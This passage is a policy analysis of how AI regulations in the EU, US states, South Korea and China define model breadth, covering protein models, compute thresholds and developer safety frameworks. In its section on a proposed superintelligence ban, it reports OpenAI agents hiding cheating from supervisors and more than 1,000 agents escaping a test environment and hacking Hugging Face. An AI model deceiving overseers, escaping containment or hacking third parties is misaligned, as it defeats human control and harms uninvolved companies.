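Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider current biological tools highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues also think the risk is hard to assess because there are few robust models of how AI could contribute to it. Qureshi and colleagues also cite others, including researchers at RAND, who expect AI to make biological or chemical weapons significantly easier to develop.

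Part of the disagreement is about how the steps combine. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin's team thinks a tool has to affect the whole chain on its own to make a real difference. Qureshi and colleagues reply that making several steps easier is enough, because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance of success to 60% for four of the steps, the chance of completing all seven doubles to 1.6%.

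But if one of the other steps, such as getting into a suitable laboratory, has only a one in 1,000 chance of success, the tool still doubles the overall chance, but only to about one in 31,000. In this made-up example, one side is right that the tools help and the other is right that the risk remains small. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines several hard practical barriers, including obtaining materials and avoiding detection, into a single step.

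They also don't discuss what the developers removed from the open version. According to the model card, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also removed the 14% of keywords associated with viruses and toxins. Hayes and colleagues then tested how well the model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the average correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for a version trained without the filtering. For other proteins, it hardly differed (0.45 compared with 0.46).

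This is fairly good evidence that the open model, as released, is of little use for the viral proteins tested. It is weaker evidence about later versions, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. It doesn't apply to the larger models, since the developers describe these measures only for the open one.

A protein model is also of little use to someone who can't judge its output. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a language model without safeguards could supply some of the missing expertise. If so, part of the risk comes from using the two models together. The EU can already address some of that risk through the language model, because the Code of Practice tells providers to consider which tools their models can use.

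### Four remedies and their drawbacks

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, accept ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it as posing systemic risk. But designation requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may have led its field in 2024, but the Commission has no way to compare its skill at protein design with a frontier language model's abilities. The provider could also object that the decision contradicts the Commission's guidelines.

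The Commission could instead revise the guidelines on its own. It could drop the language requirement, make an exception to it or add a test for generality within a field. Without the requirement, every chess or weather model above 10²³ FLOP would pass the indicative test, and the Commission would have to rely on the exception for narrow models to exclude them. A test within a field would need an agreed list of that field's tasks, which brings back the problem of how finely to divide them. None of these changes would make the open version of ESM3 pass unless the compute threshold also fell by a factor of 37, and a threshold that low would include many small language models.

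The third remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. This fits the problem best, because regulators could address a protein model's risks without classifying it as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that an amendment would take a long time. Lawmakers would have to change both the article on designation and the definition of systemic risk, which the Act limits to risks specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

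Finally, the EU could use other laws. Its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses cover some biotechnology but don't list biological AI models. Adding these models could slow their spread to other countries, but it wouldn't recall copies already downloaded, and Qureshi and colleagues point out that it wouldn't prevent misuse inside the EU. They also mention the proposed European Biotech Act, which could include rules for AI models but is at too early a stage to rely on.

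### A lower threshold for biological data

The United States briefly had a rule that covered biological models without requiring anyone to judge how general they were. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ training operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

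The largest ESM3 was about ten times over the biological threshold. Amino acid sequences make up 63% of its unique training tokens, so it would almost certainly have counted as trained primarily on biological sequences. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate. That would also have put it over the threshold, but the Arc Institute released it a month after the revocation.

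A threshold like this is easy to check and doesn't depend on whether a model writes sentences. But the two smaller versions of ESM3, including the one that anyone can download, would have fallen below it. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer who mixed the same data into a much larger collection of ordinary text would have faced the higher threshold, even if the resulting model was just as good at designing proteins.

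## Breadth in other laws and in developers' safety frameworks

Outside the EU, several laws also describe the models they cover as general or adaptable, but which models they cover depends almost entirely on a compute threshold. California, New York and South Korea have each set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One bill in the US Congress would ban models that are too capable across too many fields. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than for breadth.

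### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of "frontier models" to publish safety information and report serious incidents. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

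The EU definition depends on whether a model displays generality and performs tasks competently, whereas California's depends on what the developer designed the model for and what people could adapt it to. A model that does many things badly could therefore meet California's definition. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, quotes SB 53 as requiring "distinctive tasks" where the EU text has "distinct" ones, and neither law explains how to tell one task from another.

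A model has to meet every condition to fall under SB 53, so a lack of breadth can exclude it, but breadth alone can't bring it in. If a carmaker used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that turns camera footage into steering commands, it could argue, probably successfully, that it didn't design the model for generality of output. A language model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law however many tasks it performs. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

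SB 53 mentions modality only in its disclosure requirements. According to ZwillGen, a developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report listing the model's supported languages, output modalities and intended uses. The report would show that a model can produce speech, which is useful to anyone worried about voice fraud, but not whether it can interpret a laboratory photograph, because input modalities don't have to be listed.

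New York adopted the same definition by amending its RAISE Act. The original act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replace much of the text with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

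The amendments removed the cost condition and added a requirement that the model be a foundation model. This arguably made that part of the law less specific, since a cost in dollars is easier to check than generality of output. The original act would have covered the carmaker's model if its training cost enough, but the amended one probably wouldn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also notes that companies now count as "large" developers, with extra duties, based on their revenue instead of compute.

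### The revoked US executive order

Executive Order 14110 had the most detailed definition of the group. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Safeguards didn't exempt a model from the definition, and they don't in the EU either.

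On paper, the order's reporting duty covered only models that were both broad and dangerous. But the order told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting and, until it did, applied the duty to any model above its compute thresholds, whether or not the model was broad or dangerous. The order is no longer in force, but DLA Piper points out that SB 53 uses its main threshold, 10²⁶ operations.

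### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sorts AI systems by training compute, area of use and type of output. Safety duties depend on a training-compute threshold, which the government's implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations. The "high-impact" category depends on where people use a system, for example in health care, hiring or lending, unlike the EU's similarly named "high-impact capabilities". The act defines generative AI by outputs such as text, sound, images and video, and imposes a duty to tell users that AI produced the content.

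China's 2023 rules on generative AI services use a similar list of outputs: text, images, audio, video and other content. Its export controls also name some AI technologies by modality, and have covered speech recognition since 2020.

In both countries, whether a model is covered depends on which modalities it produces, but not on how many. A single-purpose image generator is covered as fully as a model that produces everything on the list. This makes sense for labelling rules, because a fake photograph can mislead people whether or not the model that made it can also write code.

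### Two bills on superintelligence

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Developers couldn't deploy a covered model without complying. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have to start the programme within 90 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

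The bill's trigger is again 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, though the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. Breadth appears in the definition of artificial superintelligence, which combines long periods of autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether the systems it tests could meet that definition. Meeting it wouldn't ban a model. Officials would need a way to compare a model with people across many fields, so they would have to choose a task list and a human baseline, and those choices have been a problem for every measure so far.

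The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses breadth as a trigger. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Neither definition includes a compute threshold.

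The sponsors published that summary on 3 September. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as covering systems that exceed human ability, without mentioning systems that only match it. The difference matters for existing models. GPT-5.2 won or tied most of its comparisons with professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test, which could count as matching people across a broad range of tasks. But when Epoch AI tried models on Epoch's own work, they all fell short of its standard for employees. Whether a current model is legal under the summary's definition would depend on which of these tests a court preferred.

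### The precursor traits

A court might never reach that question, because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, explains that the bill lists six such traits and that one is enough. Nobody could then develop, possess, fund or deploy the system. Reason describes two of the traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more:

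| Trait | Evidence from recent models |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research |
| Hacking into computers | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups with biological or chemical weapons |
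| Deceiving humans | OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors |
| Modifying its own functions | GPT-6 Astra wrote new tools for itself during ARC-AGI-3 games, but didn't change its weights |

The evidence on deception is an incident described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI was running a safety exercise when more than 1,000 of its agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment.

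Read literally, the first four traits fit at least one model that a leading developer has already built. The fifth is harder to judge because "functions" could mean a model's weights or the software around it. None of the five requires breadth. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a small model trained only on pathogens might help to design a weapon. The bill's definition of superintelligence would seldom determine whether a model is covered, because most general models that might meet it would already have one of the traits.

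Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who stated in their press release that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties, which Cappelletti reports can reach 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

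The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover current models because they think these are already dangerous. But that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which would have a new federal department write safety rules and then approve advanced models for release. If the precursor ban applies to nearly every frontier model, the department will have few left to approve. Stating how much acceleration or weapons help is too much would fix this but make the traits harder to test.

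Other critics object to the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic benefits. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and according to Reason, Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. Such a law would target one capability, so it would not need to define breadth.

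### Thresholds for particular dangers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "high" level in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" if it could open new ones. The framework listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for research and set no threshold for it.

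The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set more concrete thresholds. One was the ability to give significant help with weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered similar dangers and added harmful manipulation.

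Anthropic's policy still used a fairly general measure of progress to decide when to test. It called for a full round of hazard tests once a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. The policy defined this as the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic then chose safeguards based on the results of the hazard tests.

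Hazard thresholds are useful because each one points to a remedy. If a model can help someone grow a virus, the developer can filter biology questions, and if it can break into networks, the developer can restrict who uses it for security work. A high generality score doesn't point to any particular safeguard, so a developer acting on it would have to restrict harmless work such as tax returns and translations as well.

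The case for breadth is strongest for harms that don't come from a single dangerous skill. For example, the three companies' thresholds would miss a mediocre model that hundreds of employers use to reject the same applicants. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to look for errors and biases that recur across several high-stakes fields, and to track important risks that nobody can measure yet.

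Lawmakers also have practical reasons to avoid relying on hazard thresholds alone. A company needs to know before it trains a model whether a law applies, but it can't run hazard tests until it has a model to test. Companies also write their own thresholds and can revise them when a model gets close to reaching them.

SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its definition of a frontier model determines which models are covered, and large developers must then publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, which includes risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers merged this into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. "Generality of output" can stay vague without much harm, because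 the framework deals with the dangers. The compute threshold matters more, since a dangerous model below it needs no framework.

### The OECD's nine scales

None of these laws or frameworks grades how broad a model is. The closest thing to an official scale comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, which published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, and level 5 means matching the full range of human ability. These were the ratings for the AI of late 2024:

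| Ability | Level |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

The OECD doesn't add the ratings together, so a high rating in language can't offset a low one in handling objects. Vision has its own scale, whereas extra modalities add almost nothing to the ability scores proposed for the European Commission. The levels have plain descriptions that a minister or head teacher can follow, which suits the OECD's aim of helping governments plan for changes in education and work.

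The ratings are now too old to describe current AI, and even updated ratings would describe the whole field rather than a single system. The 3 for language comes from chatbots and the 2 for manipulation comes from robots. Nine narrow systems, each good at one thing, could produce the same table as one very general model. A regulator who wanted to use the scales to classify a model would have to test that model on all nine and decide how to handle manipulation for a chatbot that has no physical body.
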